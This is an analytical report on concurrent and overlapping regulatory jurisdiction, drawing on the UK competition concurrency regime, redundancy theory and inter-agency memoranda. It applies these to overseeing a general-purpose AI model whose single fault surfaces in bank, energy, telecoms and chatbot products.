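# Concurrent jurisdiction as a model for overseeing general-purpose AI across sectors

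## Why does one AI model fall under several regulators?

Under concurrent jurisdiction, two or more regulators hold the same legal power over the same conduct. British competition law works this way in energy, telecoms, finance and several other industries. The general competition authority and the industry's own regulator can each take a case, and rules determine which of them does. Concurrent jurisdiction is one of several ways to organise oversight where an industry answers to more than one authority. Some of these are based on statute and others on written agreements between the regulators.

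A general-purpose AI model can fall under several regulators because firms in different sectors use it. A single model from one company can answer a bank's customers, chase an energy supplier's unpaid bills, book a telecoms operator's repair visits and chat with the public. Finance, energy and telecoms each have their own regulator, and data protection, consumer and competition authorities work across all three. Whether methods for sharing oversight of one industry also suit a product used across industries depends on how the product reaches its users and which of the firms supplying it each regulator can give orders to.

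### From model to system to deployer

Under the definition that accompanies *Recital 100* of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, a general-purpose AI model shows "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and fits into many different downstream systems. Such a model is not a product on its own. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents to find the boundary between a model and a system. For today's neural networks, it defines a model as its trained parameters (the numbers that training fixes) and its architecture (the layout of the calculations that use those numbers). It defines a system as the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs.

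The EU AI Act distinguishes models from systems in much the same way. The European Commission, the EU's executive, applies the distinction to AI agents, meaning software that carries out actions as well as producing text. In its view, an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and usually counts as a system, because it usually has some interface. Regulators have thought much harder about systems than about models, though. Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms against 43 for "AI model", and many of those 43 define a model only by its place in a system.

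At least two firms often handle an AI model before it reaches the customer. The provider develops the model and supplies it as a download or through an API, which lets other companies' software send it requests. The deployer uses the finished system in its own work. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes other firms that may operate between the two, namely adapters, who fine-tune a model (train it further on narrower material), and integrators, who build it into an application. The roles can also merge. A developer that runs its own chatbot provides both the model and the system, and under the AI Act a deployer that substantially modifies a system becomes a provider.

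Sector regulation of AI developed when fewer parties were involved in building and deploying a system. An older credit-scoring program did one task, and its developer and the lender often built it together, so both could foresee most of the ways it might go wrong. A financial regulator with authority over the lender had nearly everything it needed to oversee the program. By contrast, the developer of a general-purpose model can foresee few of its eventual uses and may have no contact with the people who design them.

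### One fault, four products

Suppose four products use the same developer's model: a bank's credit assistant, an energy supplier's debt-collection agent, a telecoms operator's fault-repair agent, and the developer's own public chatbot. The model tends to treat questions as instructions, a fault that testing missed.

AI agents in different sectors can make the same mistake of treating a question as a request to act. A customer asks a bank's assistant whether she could borrow £2,000, and it files a loan application that appears on her credit record. A man behind on his heating bill asks his energy supplier's agent about paying £80 a month, and it sets up a plan he cannot afford. A telecoms agent books a chargeable engineer visit for a caller who only wanted to know the price. A public chatbot emails a document when the user only asked whether it could.

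The fault is in the model's parameters, so every product that runs on them has it. If the firms reach the model through an API, they all use the same parameters, and one correction by the developer repairs all four products. If they downloaded copies, each copy keeps the fault until its holder replaces it. The fault may not show in every product, however. Wang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning and prompting can make one model behave very differently even on similar tasks. If the bank requires a signature before any application goes out, its customers never notice the problem that the telecoms operator's customers complain about every week. This protects the bank's customers but makes it harder to discover that the two firms have the same problem.

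The financial regulator sees some odd loan applications at one bank, the energy regulator sees a few unaffordable repayment plans, and the communications regulator sees a dispute about call-out charges. Each can order the firm it regulates to change the product or switch it off, but none of them licenses the developer. The firms can press the developer through their contracts, but Wang and colleagues stress that the few companies that supply such models have immense market power, so an energy supplier may have little success. Finance is a partial exception, because financial regulators can directly oversee a critical third party, a supplier on which very many financial firms depend.

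Even when a regulator can act against a developer, its remedy may not change the model. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, objecting to how OpenAI had collected and processed personal data to train the underlying model. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues see a possible gap in this remedy, because it changed the service while the data may already have been embedded in the model. By contrast, when a Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a companion app, of producing obscene material, it attributed the fault to the components they had added rather than to the underlying model.

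Wang and colleagues argue against regulating the model instead of its products as a general approach. Lending decisions, legal drafting and children's stories raise different worries, and they share mostly technical features, such as the model's size or the computing power used to build it. Rules based on those features end up broad and shallow. This argument seems right for harms that depend on context. An energy regulator, for example, is better placed than a specialist in neural networks to judge whether £80 a month is a fair repayment plan, because that is a question about household debt. The argument is less convincing for the fault in the example, which has a single cause that three of the four firms can work around but cannot easily remove. Wang and colleagues themselves hold that upstream providers should not escape responsibility, because those providers control the core components.

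### Exclusive, concurrent and overlapping jurisdiction

Exclusive jurisdiction means that only one regulator may act on the conduct. In the UK, for example, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the general competition regulator, has sole responsibility for merger control even in the regulated industries, as the law firm Macfarlanes notes in *A decade of enhanced concurrent competition enforcement*.

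The CMA and Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, have concurrent jurisdiction over price-fixing between electricity companies. Both can investigate it under the same prohibition in the Competition Act 1998. The *Annual report on concurrency for 2026* (2026) lists eight sector regulators that share the CMA's competition powers, including Ofcom for communications and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for financial services.

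Two details of the British scheme matter for AI. First, according to the CMA's guidance, *Regulated Industries* (2014), concurrency depends on what the conduct relates to, not who the firm is. A software company with no energy licence could therefore come within Ofgem's competition powers if its conduct concerned the supply of electricity. Second, once the authorities have settled who takes a case, the others may not use the same enforcement powers on it unless that authority formally transfers the case or the CMA takes it over.

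Overlapping jurisdiction looks similar to concurrent jurisdiction, but each regulator acts on the same event under its own law. In the earlier example of the loan application that nobody asked for, a financial regulator would ask whether the bank had delivered a good outcome for its customer. A data protection authority would ask whether the bank had a lawful ground for sending her details to a credit reference agency.

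Most AI cases that involve several regulators are overlaps, in which each regulator enforces a different law. The main exception is competition law. If two telecoms operators' pricing agents colluded, Ofcom and the CMA would have the same power to act. In nearly every other area, one regulator cannot stand in for another, so the rule that one case has one authority cannot simply carry over. If the data protection authority stood aside for the financial regulator, the bank might be penalised for treating its customer badly without anyone deciding whether it broke data protection law. The regulators also have to avoid contradicting each other, for instance where one wants the bank to keep a full record of every conversation and another wants it to hold less personal data.

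Terms for shared jurisdiction vary. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012), the standard American treatment, uses "overlapping" for agencies with essentially the same function, such as the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission in competition enforcement. This is close to what British lawyers mean by "concurrent". The paper treats food safety separately, as a field of related but distinct assignments. Fifteen federal agencies share that field. For example, the Food and Drug Administration sets standards for most food, the Department of Agriculture sets them for meat and poultry, and the Environmental Protection Agency limits pesticide residues. AI oversight resembles the food system far more than competition enforcement.

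### Who can reach whom

The table below matches kinds of regulator to the firms in the example. For four of the UK bodies, it uses the remits given in the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a joint paper by those regulators. The last row reflects the AI Act, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended in July.

| Kind of regulator | Firms within its reach | Harm it can act on |
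|---|---|---|
| Financial conduct regulator (UK: FCA) | The bank | Poor outcomes for financial customers, such as an unrequested loan application |
| Energy regulator (Great Britain: Ofgem) | The energy supplier | Breaches of the supply licence, such as mistreatment of customers in debt |
| Communications regulator (UK: Ofcom) | The telecoms operator; also the developer, if its chatbot counts as a search or user-to-user service | Failures of telecoms service or security; illegal content, and content harmful to children |
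| Data protection authority (UK: Information Commissioner's Office) | All four firms, where they handle personal data | Unlawful use of personal data; significant automated decisions without meaningful human involvement |
| Competition and consumer authority (UK: CMA) | All four firms | Collusion and abuse of market power; misleading or unfair treatment of consumers |
| AI authority (EU: the AI Office and national market surveillance authorities) | The developer, for the model; providers and deployers of AI systems | Breaches of duties under the AI Act |

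In the table, the developer appears mainly under bodies that cover the whole economy, which know the least about lending, energy debt or telephone networks. The regulators with that knowledge mostly have no power over the developer. None of the UK bodies listed covers the reliability of the model itself. The data protection authority could pursue the emailed document if it contained personal data, and the CMA could pursue the call-out charge as unfair trading, but each would be dealing only with a consequence of the fault.

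### Gaps, duplication and forum shopping

A gap is harmful conduct that no regulator deals with. It can arise because no regulator has legal authority over the firm or the conduct, or because at least one regulator could act but none does.

A field can have many regulators and still lack a necessary regulatory power. Before the reforms of 2010, five federal agencies divided American financial regulation. Freeman and Rossi recount that critics called this system duplicative, and also inadequate because it left certain nonbank financial institutions unregulated. The number of regulators involved with an AI model is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone can order the developer to repair it.

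Regulators leave powers unused for more ordinary reasons. Each sector regulator in the example may have twenty complaints on file, too few to justify an investigation, while the total across the sectors would easily justify one. Or each may assume that another is dealing with the problem. Freeman and Rossi count this sort of drift, which at the extreme ends in inaction, among the drawbacks of shared authority. The customer with the unaffordable repayment plan can't feel the difference between an unused power and a missing one, but the remedies differ. Better information, a deadline or more staff may be enough to get an existing power used, but a missing power requires new legislation, because regulators cannot by agreement give each other powers that none of them has.

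The opposite complaint is duplication, which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, defines as two or more agencies engaging in the same activities or providing the same services to the same beneficiaries. If four regulators each asked the developer for the same test of how often its model mistakes questions for instructions, that would be duplication, and the repeated requests would add expense without producing new information. Some apparent duplication is useful, though. The Department of Justice can bring criminal cases against cartels, while the Federal Trade Commission tends to seek orders about future conduct, and Freeman and Rossi note that a second agency can provide insurance if the first fails. GAO's *Opportunities to Reduce Duplication, Overlap, and Fragmentation* (2026) likewise accepts that complex work may call for several agencies, provided that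 someone manages the arrangement.

In forum shopping, a firm arranges its location, legal form or product to fall under the regulator it prefers. The bank might run its credit assistant from a subsidiary abroad, or present it as a budgeting tool that also mentions loans. *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, a chapter on American banks, argues that banks could shop around because each regulator had distinct authority over its own institutions, not because there were too many regulators. On this account, a bank that chose the weakest regulator escaped the others. If the argument holds beyond banking, giving regulators more shared authority would leave firms less room to choose among them.

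Regulators and legislators have three main ways to manage these problems. A concurrency duty legally requires regulators that share a power to consult one another, exchange information and agree who takes a case. A memorandum of understanding is a written agreement between regulators on how they will cooperate, and is usually not enforceable in court. Northern Ireland's Utility Regulator has one with the CMA. A lead-regulator rule puts one regulator in charge of a firm or case that concerns several. In the example, this would mean choosing which regulator deals with the developer.

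## Do regulators that share a power use it more or leave it to each other?

In theory, giving several regulators the same power over an AI developer could close a gap in oversight, since one of them should act. But each might also wait for another, leaving the developer with less scrutiny than a single regulator would have given it. The best British evidence comes from competition law, where sector regulators have shared powers with the CMA under strengthened rules since 2014.

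### The arithmetic of backup

Martin Landau, a political scientist, argued in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) that duplicate agencies could protect the public in the same way that spare parts protect a machine. Reformers have often treated two agencies with one job as waste, but engineers make reliable machines out of unreliable parts by adding spares. A pilot with a damaged rudder, for example, can still land if the aircraft has other means of steering. When parts fail independently, each spare cuts the chance of total failure by the same proportion, so a few spares can make it much less likely.

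In a hypothetical example, one regulator acts on 60% of the cases that deserve action and misses 40%. A second regulator, equally good and working independently, misses 40% of the cases the first one missed. Together they miss 16% of cases (0.4 × 0.4) and act on 84%.

This result depends heavily on the two regulators missing cases independently. Regulators that read the same complaints will tend to miss the same things. Suppose a quarter of the bad cases leave no trace that either regulator could notice, and each acts on 80% of the rest. Each still catches 60% alone (0.75 × 0.8), but together they catch 72% instead of the 84% they would catch if their misses were independent, so the second regulator adds half as much. Faults in AI models may often go unnoticed in this way. If a bank's signature step hides the fault from customers, it also hides it from every regulator that relies on customer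 complaints.

A further problem is that regulators, unlike spare parts, know about each other. Michael Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) models a politician who decides how many agencies get a task, and agencies that have their own preferences and choose how hard to work. In the model, extra agencies help the politician when none of them shares her aims. They help less if even one agency wants roughly what she wants, and the agencies may then rely on each other so much that several achieve less than one would alone.

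A simpler game, the volunteer's dilemma, shows how this can happen between regulators that both care about the result. Suppose a good result is worth twice the effort of pursuing a case. A regulator on its own would pursue every case, but with a second regulator present, each would rather the other did the work. If nobody settles who goes first and both behave alike, the stable outcome is for each to act half the time, so neither acts in a quarter of cases.

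The same thing can happen to the pair that started at 60%. If each regulator slackens to 30% because the other exists, 49% of cases escape both (0.7 × 0.7) and the pair catches 51%, fewer than one regulator caught alone. The pair breaks even with that one regulator when each catches about 37%, so each can slacken by more than a third before the public would have been better off with one.

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen was more optimistic about sharing in *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (2006). Gersen classified American statutes by whether they give an agency exclusive authority and whether the agencies together cover the whole field. Jurisdiction "underlaps" where no agency has power over part of the field. Gersen argued that a legislature may create overlap deliberately, because agencies that compete have a reason to build expertise and show what they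 can do. Whether agencies compete or leave the work to each other probably depends on who gets the credit. An agency that gains standing from a successful case will want to act first, while one that expects mainly a long lawsuit will be happy to wait.

A concurrency duty makes regulators agree who takes each case. That ought to solve the volunteer's dilemma, because everyone knows which regulator is responsible. It also avoids duplication, whereas two regulators that each independently pursued 60% of cases would both pursue 36% of them. The pair still catches 84% of cases if the second regulator takes a fresh look at whatever the first one declines, but only 60% if it treats the first regulator's refusal as final.

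### How a British competition case gets its regulator

The Competition Act 1998 contains two prohibitions. Chapter I bans agreements between firms that restrict competition, and Chapter II bans the abuse of a dominant market position. The CMA can enforce both across the economy. The eight sector regulators can enforce them in their own industries. Besides Ofcom, Ofgem and the FCA, these are:

- the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR)
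- the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), for airports and air traffic services
- the Office of Rail and Road (ORR)
- Ofwat, for water in England and Wales
- the Utility Regulator, for energy and water in Northern Ireland.

The sharing is not quite complete, since only the CMA can prosecute the criminal cartel offence.

Parliament strengthened the arrangements in the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013. It wanted the sector regulators to make better use of the powers and to coordinate better with the competition authority. The detailed procedure is in the Competition Act 1998 (Concurrency) Regulations 2014, and the CMA's *Review of the competition concurrency arrangements* (2024) describes how it works in practice. A case goes through roughly these steps:

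1. A regulator that suspects a breach consults the other authorities with jurisdiction before it uses its powers.
2. They agree which of them is best placed to investigate. If they cannot agree, the CMA decides.
3. The chosen authority investigates, and the others can lend it staff and expertise.
4. It sends the others drafts of its main documents for comment before it issues them. The first of these is usually the statement of objections, which sets out the provisional case against the firm.
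5. Until the statement of objections goes out, the CMA can require a sector regulator to hand over the case.
6. The authority finds an infringement, accepts binding promises from the firm (called commitments), or closes the case. A firm can appeal against an infringement decision to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, which looks at the merits afresh.

Memoranda between the CMA and each regulator set out the working details. All nine bodies also belong to the UK Competition Network, where they discuss cases and methods. In October 2025 the network held a workshop at Ofcom's offices on how to find cases. The CMA described how it uses data science to screen public procurement records for signs of bid-rigging, according to its June 2026 annual report.

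Some rules are meant to stop regulators from ignoring the shared power. One of them, the primacy obligation, requires a regulator to consider whether the Competition Act would be more appropriate before it uses certain powers under its own sector's law. In practice this seems to change little. In March 2026, for example, ORR found that Northern Trains had broken its licence obligations on disability awareness training for staff. ORR considered whether to proceed under competition law instead, and concluded that poor training could not be a competition infringement. According to the CMA, none of the regulators that had to consider the question in the year to March 2026 switched to the Competition Act as a result.

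The 2013 Act also lets ministers take the shared powers away from a sector regulator, which is a harsher incentive. In Ting's model, the ability to end an agency's jurisdiction can make a second agency unnecessary. The threat has had little visible effect in the UK. The Utility Regulator in Northern Ireland opened no Competition Act case in the ten years to 2024 and still has its powers.

### Eight decisions in ten years

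In the ten years before the new rules, sector regulators made two infringement decisions between them. In the ten years after, they made eight. The CMA uses these figures as evidence of improvement, and lists the completed cases behind the later one:

| Authority | Infringement decisions, 2014–2024 | Commitments decisions, 2014–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 3 | 0 |
| FCA | 2 | 0 |
| Ofgem | 1 | 3 |
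| PSR | 1 | 0 |
| CAA | 1 | 0 |
| ORR | 0 | 2 |
| Ofwat | 0 | 2 |
| Utility Regulator | 0 | 0 |
| CMA, in the regulated sectors | 2 | 3 |

The two decades behind the fourfold rise are not directly comparable. The FCA gained its competition powers only in 2015, and the PSR was a new body, so neither could have contributed to the earlier total. The CAA's one decision concerned parking at East Midlands Airport, and its powers over airport services come from a 2012 Act. Without those three regulators, the count still rises from two to four, though with numbers this small one more case would make a large difference. Some of the increase came from adding regulators, which is consistent with Landau's argument but is little evidence of whether the coordination rules worked.

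The eight regulators also averaged one decision each in ten years, so few of their investigators will have seen a case through to an infringement decision.

Counting only infringement decisions, however, misses much useful work. For example, Ofgem's case against the gas network company SGN ended in a commitments decision. Since 2018 SGN had refused to adopt certain high-pressure pipe connections that other companies had built, and Ofgem feared this would shut out SGN's rivals. Ofgem opened its investigation in March 2024, SGN offered commitments in April 2025 and revised them in July, and Ofgem accepted them that December. SGN now has to publish and follow a process for assessing rivals' connections. Ofgem never ruled on whether SGN had broken the law, so the case adds nothing to the count of infringements or to precedent.

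The FCA has relied on an even lighter tool, letters to firms. Between gaining its powers in 2015 and the 2024 review, it sent 59 "on notice" letters, which ask a firm to take specific action on a competition concern, and 44 advisory letters, which explain the law. The FCA told the CMA that many of them changed firms' behaviour faster than a formal investigation would have. UK Finance, the banking trade body, agreed that the threat of FCA action can deter. This is probably the best evidence that a sector regulator can use a shared power in ways a general authority would find harder, since the FCA already supervises the firms and they have good reason to answer its letters. But the evidence is weak, because it consists of the opinions of the regulator that sent the letters and of a body that represents the recipients.

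By the end of 2024 the CMA had never used its power to take over a case from a sector regulator. It explained that it had raised concerns about consistency with sector regulators on several occasions and resolved them through discussion. The power can have an effect without being used if regulators listen more carefully to an authority that could take their case away. But it is a limited answer to free-riding because it applies only to cases that a sector regulator is already investigating. If the regulator never opened a case, the CMA would have to start its own.

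### Why might a regulator leave the power unused?

Some of the lawyers, firms and officials who took part in the CMA's review thought the CMA alone should enforce competition law. They argued that sector regulators have many other duties, which crowd out competition work. Ofgem, for instance, had to put a great deal of effort into handling the rapid rise in wholesale energy prices, and an investigation that might take several years is easy to postpone in an emergency.

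Critics also pointed to the regulators' relationships with firms. A sector regulator deals with the same companies for years and needs their cooperation on safety, prices and investment. Accusing one of them of breaking competition law puts that cooperation at risk. A few participants told the CMA they had seen a regulator consider the interests of the firms or the sector when deciding whether to use its powers.

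Expertise is a more mundane difficulty but perhaps a more serious one. The FCA and Ofcom have fairly large numbers of people who can run a competition case, and the other six regulators have fewer. Ofgem, with around 1,500 staff, still struggled to recruit people with the right skills and decided to train its own. Its investigators do other work when it has no competition case in progress. The CMA describes a "reinforcing cycle" in which a regulator that rarely brings cases loses the people who know how, so the next case is slower, more expensive and therefore less likely to happen.

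The CAA has few competition cases partly because the law defines its powers narrowly. It can enforce competition law at airport car parks only if they form part of the terminal or have pedestrian access to it, and it has no competition powers over airlines, although it regulates their safety. The CMA recommended that the government consider widening the CAA's remit so that it would have enough cases to maintain a team.

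Finally, critics argued that the CMA holds back in sectors with their own regulator. If so, both sides are deferring, the sector regulator because it is busy and short of specialists, and the CMA because it assumes the sector regulator is handling the matter. This is close to the free-riding in Ting's model, but much of the sector regulator's reluctance would exist even if it held the power alone, because problems like Ofgem's staff shortage aren't a response to the CMA.

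The CMA accepted that some of these factors discourage enforcement. Its main reply was that sector regulators add capacity and take different cases. They know their markets and are more likely to notice when something is wrong. They also pursue cases that matter to their own strategy but that the CMA would be unlikely to prioritise, so giving all the power to the CMA would probably mean fewer cases overall. A regulator that can choose between a new rule and a competition investigation may also pick the better tool. In 2021, for example, Ofcom imposed access rules to open BT's ducts and poles to rival broadband companies because it decided that competition law would be too slow and uncertain.

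The CMA concluded that, on balance, there would be less enforcement if it alone had the powers, though it conceded that nobody can be certain. It was judging a regime that it leads, on the basis of 13 written responses, a roundtable and some meetings. Many of the participants were sector regulators or the firms they regulate, and a firm could like the present system because it is effective or because it is mild. But the alternative would have given the CMA more power, so the conclusion isn't simply self-serving.

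The more basic problem is that there is no comparison group. Nobody ran British energy or telecoms under a single competition enforcer during the same decade. Airlines come closest, since the CAA lacks competition powers over them, but one industry with its own peculiarities could not settle the question. Other countries give all competition enforcement to one authority, or merge the competition authority with the utility regulators, but the review only mentions them and doesn't compare their results. The rise in decisions is therefore compatible with the view that sharing works, and also with the view that a well-funded single authority would have done better.

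The CMA's argument about capacity seems plausible for AI, within limits. A regulator that reads energy suppliers' debt-collection data every month is much more likely to notice an AI agent setting up unaffordable repayment plans than an authority that looks at energy occasionally. But although the regulator can notice the problem with its ordinary expertise, investigating the developer would require people who understand how the model works. If six of eight regulators struggle to keep enough competition lawyers and economists, they would probably find it even harder to keep a team of machine-learning specialists for a case that comes up once in ten years.

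### Shared consumer powers

The CMA and every sector regulator except the PSR also share the power to enforce general consumer law, which is more relevant than competition law to many AI harms, such as the telecoms agent's unwanted call-out charges. Most of the sector regulators have made little formal use of this power. The main exception is the FCA, which has worked with the CMA on unfair terms in consumer contracts.

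The CMA attributes this mainly to cost. To enforce general consumer law, a sector regulator has to go to court, and under the older rules the court could order a firm to stop but could not fine it. Under its own licensing regime, the same regulator can make a decision and impose a fine without going to court. Almost any regulator with that choice would use its own rules. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 narrowed the difference by allowing courts to impose penalties. It also gave the CMA, but not sector regulators, the power to decide consumer cases and fine firms directly.

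This neglect differs from free-riding because a regulator leaves the shared power unused when it has an easier one of its own. That may do little harm where the easier power applies. But for firms outside the licensing regime, a sector regulator may have only general consumer law to use. Most AI developers are outside it, so regulators would be relying on the power they have practised least.

### The year to March 2026

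Only two of the eight sector regulators used their Competition Act enforcement powers between April 2025 and March 2026, according to the CMA. Across the regulated sectors, the CMA and the sector regulators together opened four investigations, accepted commitments in one case (SGN's) and made no infringement decisions.

| Year to 31 March | Investigations opened | Infringement decisions | Cases open at year end |
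|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 2021 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 2022 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| 2023 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| 2024 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| 2025 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2026 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

One year without an infringement decision means little, because there are usually only one or two a year and cases take several years. New investigations returned to their normal number after a very low year. It may matter more that no authority issued a statement of objections in the regulated sectors during the year, which suggests that few decisions are close.

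No one sent a warning or advisory letter in those sectors either, while the CMA sent 39 in the rest of the economy over the same period. The FCA's letters were one of the CMA's best examples of what sharing can achieve, so a year with none is a reason to be careful about assuming that success will continue. The lack of letters could also mean that the FCA has moved its effort into formal cases. In March 2026 it opened investigations into Mastercard, Visa and PayPal over the funding and use of PayPal's digital wallet, with help from the PSR.

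Firms and customers can also act as a backup to regulators by bringing their own competition claims. Merchants, for example, are suing Visa and Mastercard over card fees in linked cases worth more than £1 billion. A private claimant doesn't share the regulators' priorities or care about their relationships with firms, so its failures should be more independent of theirs. But sector legislation can block private claims. The Water Industry Act 1991 excludes some of them, and for that reason a claim that six water companies had abused dominant positions by understating their pollution incidents failed. The Court of Appeal upheld that result in March 2026.

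### Three authorities and one payment scheme

An episode in January 2026 shows how the authorities decide which of them will handle a question and whether to investigate at all. The UK Payments Initiative was developing a scheme for commercial variable recurring payments, which let customers give a company ongoing permission to collect payments from their bank accounts. It planned a centralised access fee. Such a fee is an obvious candidate for investigation under Chapter I, because the industry sets a price on which firms might otherwise have competed. The FCA, the PSR and the CMA could each have opened a case.

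On 15 January the FCA and the PSR wrote to the CMA to ask for its position (*Open Banking commercial Variable Recurring Payments*, 2026). The CMA's chief executive, Cardell (2026), was able to reply the next day because the three regulators had already consulted on the text. On 20 January the FCA and the PSR announced in their joint *Prioritisation Statement* that they would not prioritise an investigation of the pricing arrangements for the time being. The CMA confirmed that it did not intend to take a different position.

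The CMA later said it had started from the view that the FCA and the PSR were better placed to decide, because they had the sector expertise, the FCA was leading the work on open banking, and both had discussed the pricing model closely with the industry. The CMA also wanted to give firms enough certainty to go ahead with a scheme that might benefit consumers.

The firms needed a common position from the FCA and the CMA, because a promise from the FCA alone would have given them little assurance if the CMA could open a case the following week. Providing one is an advantage of a concurrency duty, and AI developers that face several regulators would value something similar.

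Leaving the decision to the sector regulators reduced redundancy. The CMA based its position on the information that the FCA and the PSR had set out, so it had no separate check if that information was incomplete. In the earlier example, this is like the second regulator reviewing a case the first had declined but relying on the first one's information, which leaves the chance of catching a mistake much closer to 60% than to 84%. The CMA also counted the sector regulators' close discussion with the industry as a reason to leave the decision to them, although critics think such discussion is one of the things that makes sector regulators reluctant to enforce.

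The authorities did limit the risk by making their position temporary. According to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators give clarity on enforcement approach for open banking pricing models* (2026), all three may reconsider if new information emerges, or if legislation that the government expected by the end of 2026 is not in place by July 2027. Regulators that agree to leave an AI product alone could also set a date for reopening the question, which is an easy safeguard to add.

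### From referral to recommendation

Regulators also share the power to study whole markets, and the government wants to change the rules for these studies. At present, a sector regulator can study a market and refer it to the CMA, which must then carry out an in-depth investigation. This is an unusually strong remedy for free-riding, since one regulator can oblige another to act.

Ofcom used the power on cloud computing, which is about as close as the British record comes to general-purpose AI because banks, energy suppliers and telecoms operators all rent it from a few large companies. Ofcom began a market study in 2022 and referred the market to the CMA in October 2023. In July 2025 the CMA's inquiry group found that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power, and recommended that the CMA's board consider using its newer powers over digital markets. In March 2026 the board decided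 to continue talking to both companies about their charges for moving data and how well their services work together. It also decided to open an investigation into Microsoft's business software in May. A sector regulator could therefore start a case about companies that supply the whole economy and pass it to an authority with wider powers, but more than three years passed between the start of Ofcom's study and the start of the Microsoft investigation.

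The UK government's *Refining our competition regime*, a consultation that opened in January 2026, proposes to replace separate market studies and market investigations with a single market review. Sector regulators would lose the power to refer a market for investigation and could only recommend that the CMA review it. With the CMA's agreement, they could also take over monitoring and enforcing remedies in their own sectors. The consultation also proposes stronger CMA powers to investigate algorithms in competition and consumer cases.

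The shorter process would help if it works. According to the UK government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026), the process can currently take over three years, and the government promises to reduce this to 18 to 24 months in most cases. But replacing a reference with a recommendation would remove the CMA's obligation to act. There is a reasonable case for this, because a market investigation occupies a large team for one to two years and the CMA has to provide the staff. However, it would also make it easier for a case to end with both authorities believing they had done their part, the sector regulator because it had made its recommendation and the CMA because it had other priorities. The CMA says in its *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation* that it supports the great majority of the government's package.

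The government announced a Competition Reform Bill in the King's Speech of 13 May 2026, but its final details would depend on the consultation. At the end of October the responses were still being analysed, according to the consultation page, and the Starmer government that had launched the consultation was no longer in office.

Elsewhere ministers have chosen to merge regulators. Under the plans in the King's Speech, a new water regulator would take over Ofwat's functions and the water-related functions of three other bodies, and the PSR would become part of the FCA. The bill that would probably carry out the PSR merger had reached committee stage in the House of Commons by 27 November 2026, according to the UK Parliament's page for the *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026). The UK government argues that firms will deal with fewer overlapping regulators and get faster decisions. A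 merger ends free-riding between the two bodies, but it also removes whatever backup they gave each other. Merging is feasible in payments because the FCA and the PSR oversee many of the same firms. Regulators whose industries use the same AI model have much less in common, so it would make little sense to merge Ofgem with the FCA because both deal with chatbots.

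## What can a memorandum of understanding settle?

The CMA's memoranda with the sector regulators only supplement a legal duty to consult. Many other regulators have no such duty and cooperate under a memorandum alone. Authorities in different countries also sign memoranda, as UK and EU financial authorities have done on critical third parties. The regulators in the AI example would probably begin with a memorandum too, because they could sign one without waiting for Parliament.

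Freeman and Rossi call the memorandum perhaps the most pervasive coordination tool in the American federal government. Agencies use memoranda to mark out jurisdiction, exchange information, run joint projects, combine their approvals and, more rarely, agree on policy. The documents are often under ten pages, and nobody keeps a central collection of them.

### Clause by clause

*Safeguarding and Securing the Open Internet FCC-FTC Memorandum of Understanding*, signed in April 2024, concerns companies that sell internet access. It is an agreement between the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American communications networks, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law across most of the economy. The two-page agreement leaves out several things that agencies often include, so the table adds fuller clauses from other American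 memoranda. Freeman and Rossi describe most of these, and the clause on notice comes from an announcement by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2014), which regulates derivatives.

| Matter | FCC–FTC memorandum of 2024 | A fuller clause elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Acts and practices of internet service providers | Energy Star labels (2009): the environment agency leads on appliances, the energy department on buildings |
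| Who acts first | No clause | Prescription drug advertising (1954): only one of the two agencies brings a case against a firm, unless the public interest requires otherwise |
| Notice | No clause | Energy markets (2014): each agency tells the other about activity that may fall under both |
| Information | The agencies recognise that each has expertise useful to the other | Energy trading (2005): a procedure for requesting futures data, with limits on who may see them |
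| Disputes | No clause | Energy Star labels (2009): a joint board of senior officials keeps the two programmes from duplicating each other |
| Review | The agencies may amend the text in writing; either may leave on 30 days' notice | Some memoranda set a deadline for revisiting the agreement |
| Legal status | Neither agency's legal authority changes, and nobody gains a right to enforce the agreement | Courts generally cannot enforce other memoranda either |

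The missing clauses matter less because the agencies left two older memoranda in force, one on telemarketing from 2003 and one on consumer protection from 2015. But an internet provider would have to read all three to find out which agency would handle a complaint.

The commitment is weak, since the exit clause lets an agency leave after a 30-day wait. An agency could also stay in and stop cooperating, because no outsider could take it to court for that.

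A notice clause would probably help most with the faulty AI model. An energy regulator that has received a few complaints about unaffordable repayment plans has no reason to suspect a problem at banks. If it had agreed to tell other regulators whenever it traced a complaint to a model that firms in their sectors might also use, someone could count the complaints across sectors. The trigger would need careful wording. Two agencies that watch the same traders can usually recognise a case that concerns both, but an energy regulator may not know which model a supplier uses, let alone who else uses it.

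### Why a memorandum cannot create a power

A regulator's power to fine a firm, or to order it to change a product, comes from legislation. A memorandum can only govern how the regulator uses the discretion it already has. A simple test is whether the regulator could lawfully do the same thing without the memorandum. An energy regulator may generally decide for itself which cases to pursue first, so it can promise to let the financial regulator start. But it cannot order an AI developer to retrain a model if no statute covers the developer, even if another regulator agrees to the order.

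Regulators also can't give up their powers through a memorandum. In the 2015 memorandum, the FCC and the FTC agreed that enforcement by the FTC would not limit the FCC's authority. The FCC could therefore still act against a company that had settled with the FTC. British competition cases avoid this because only one authority can handle each case.

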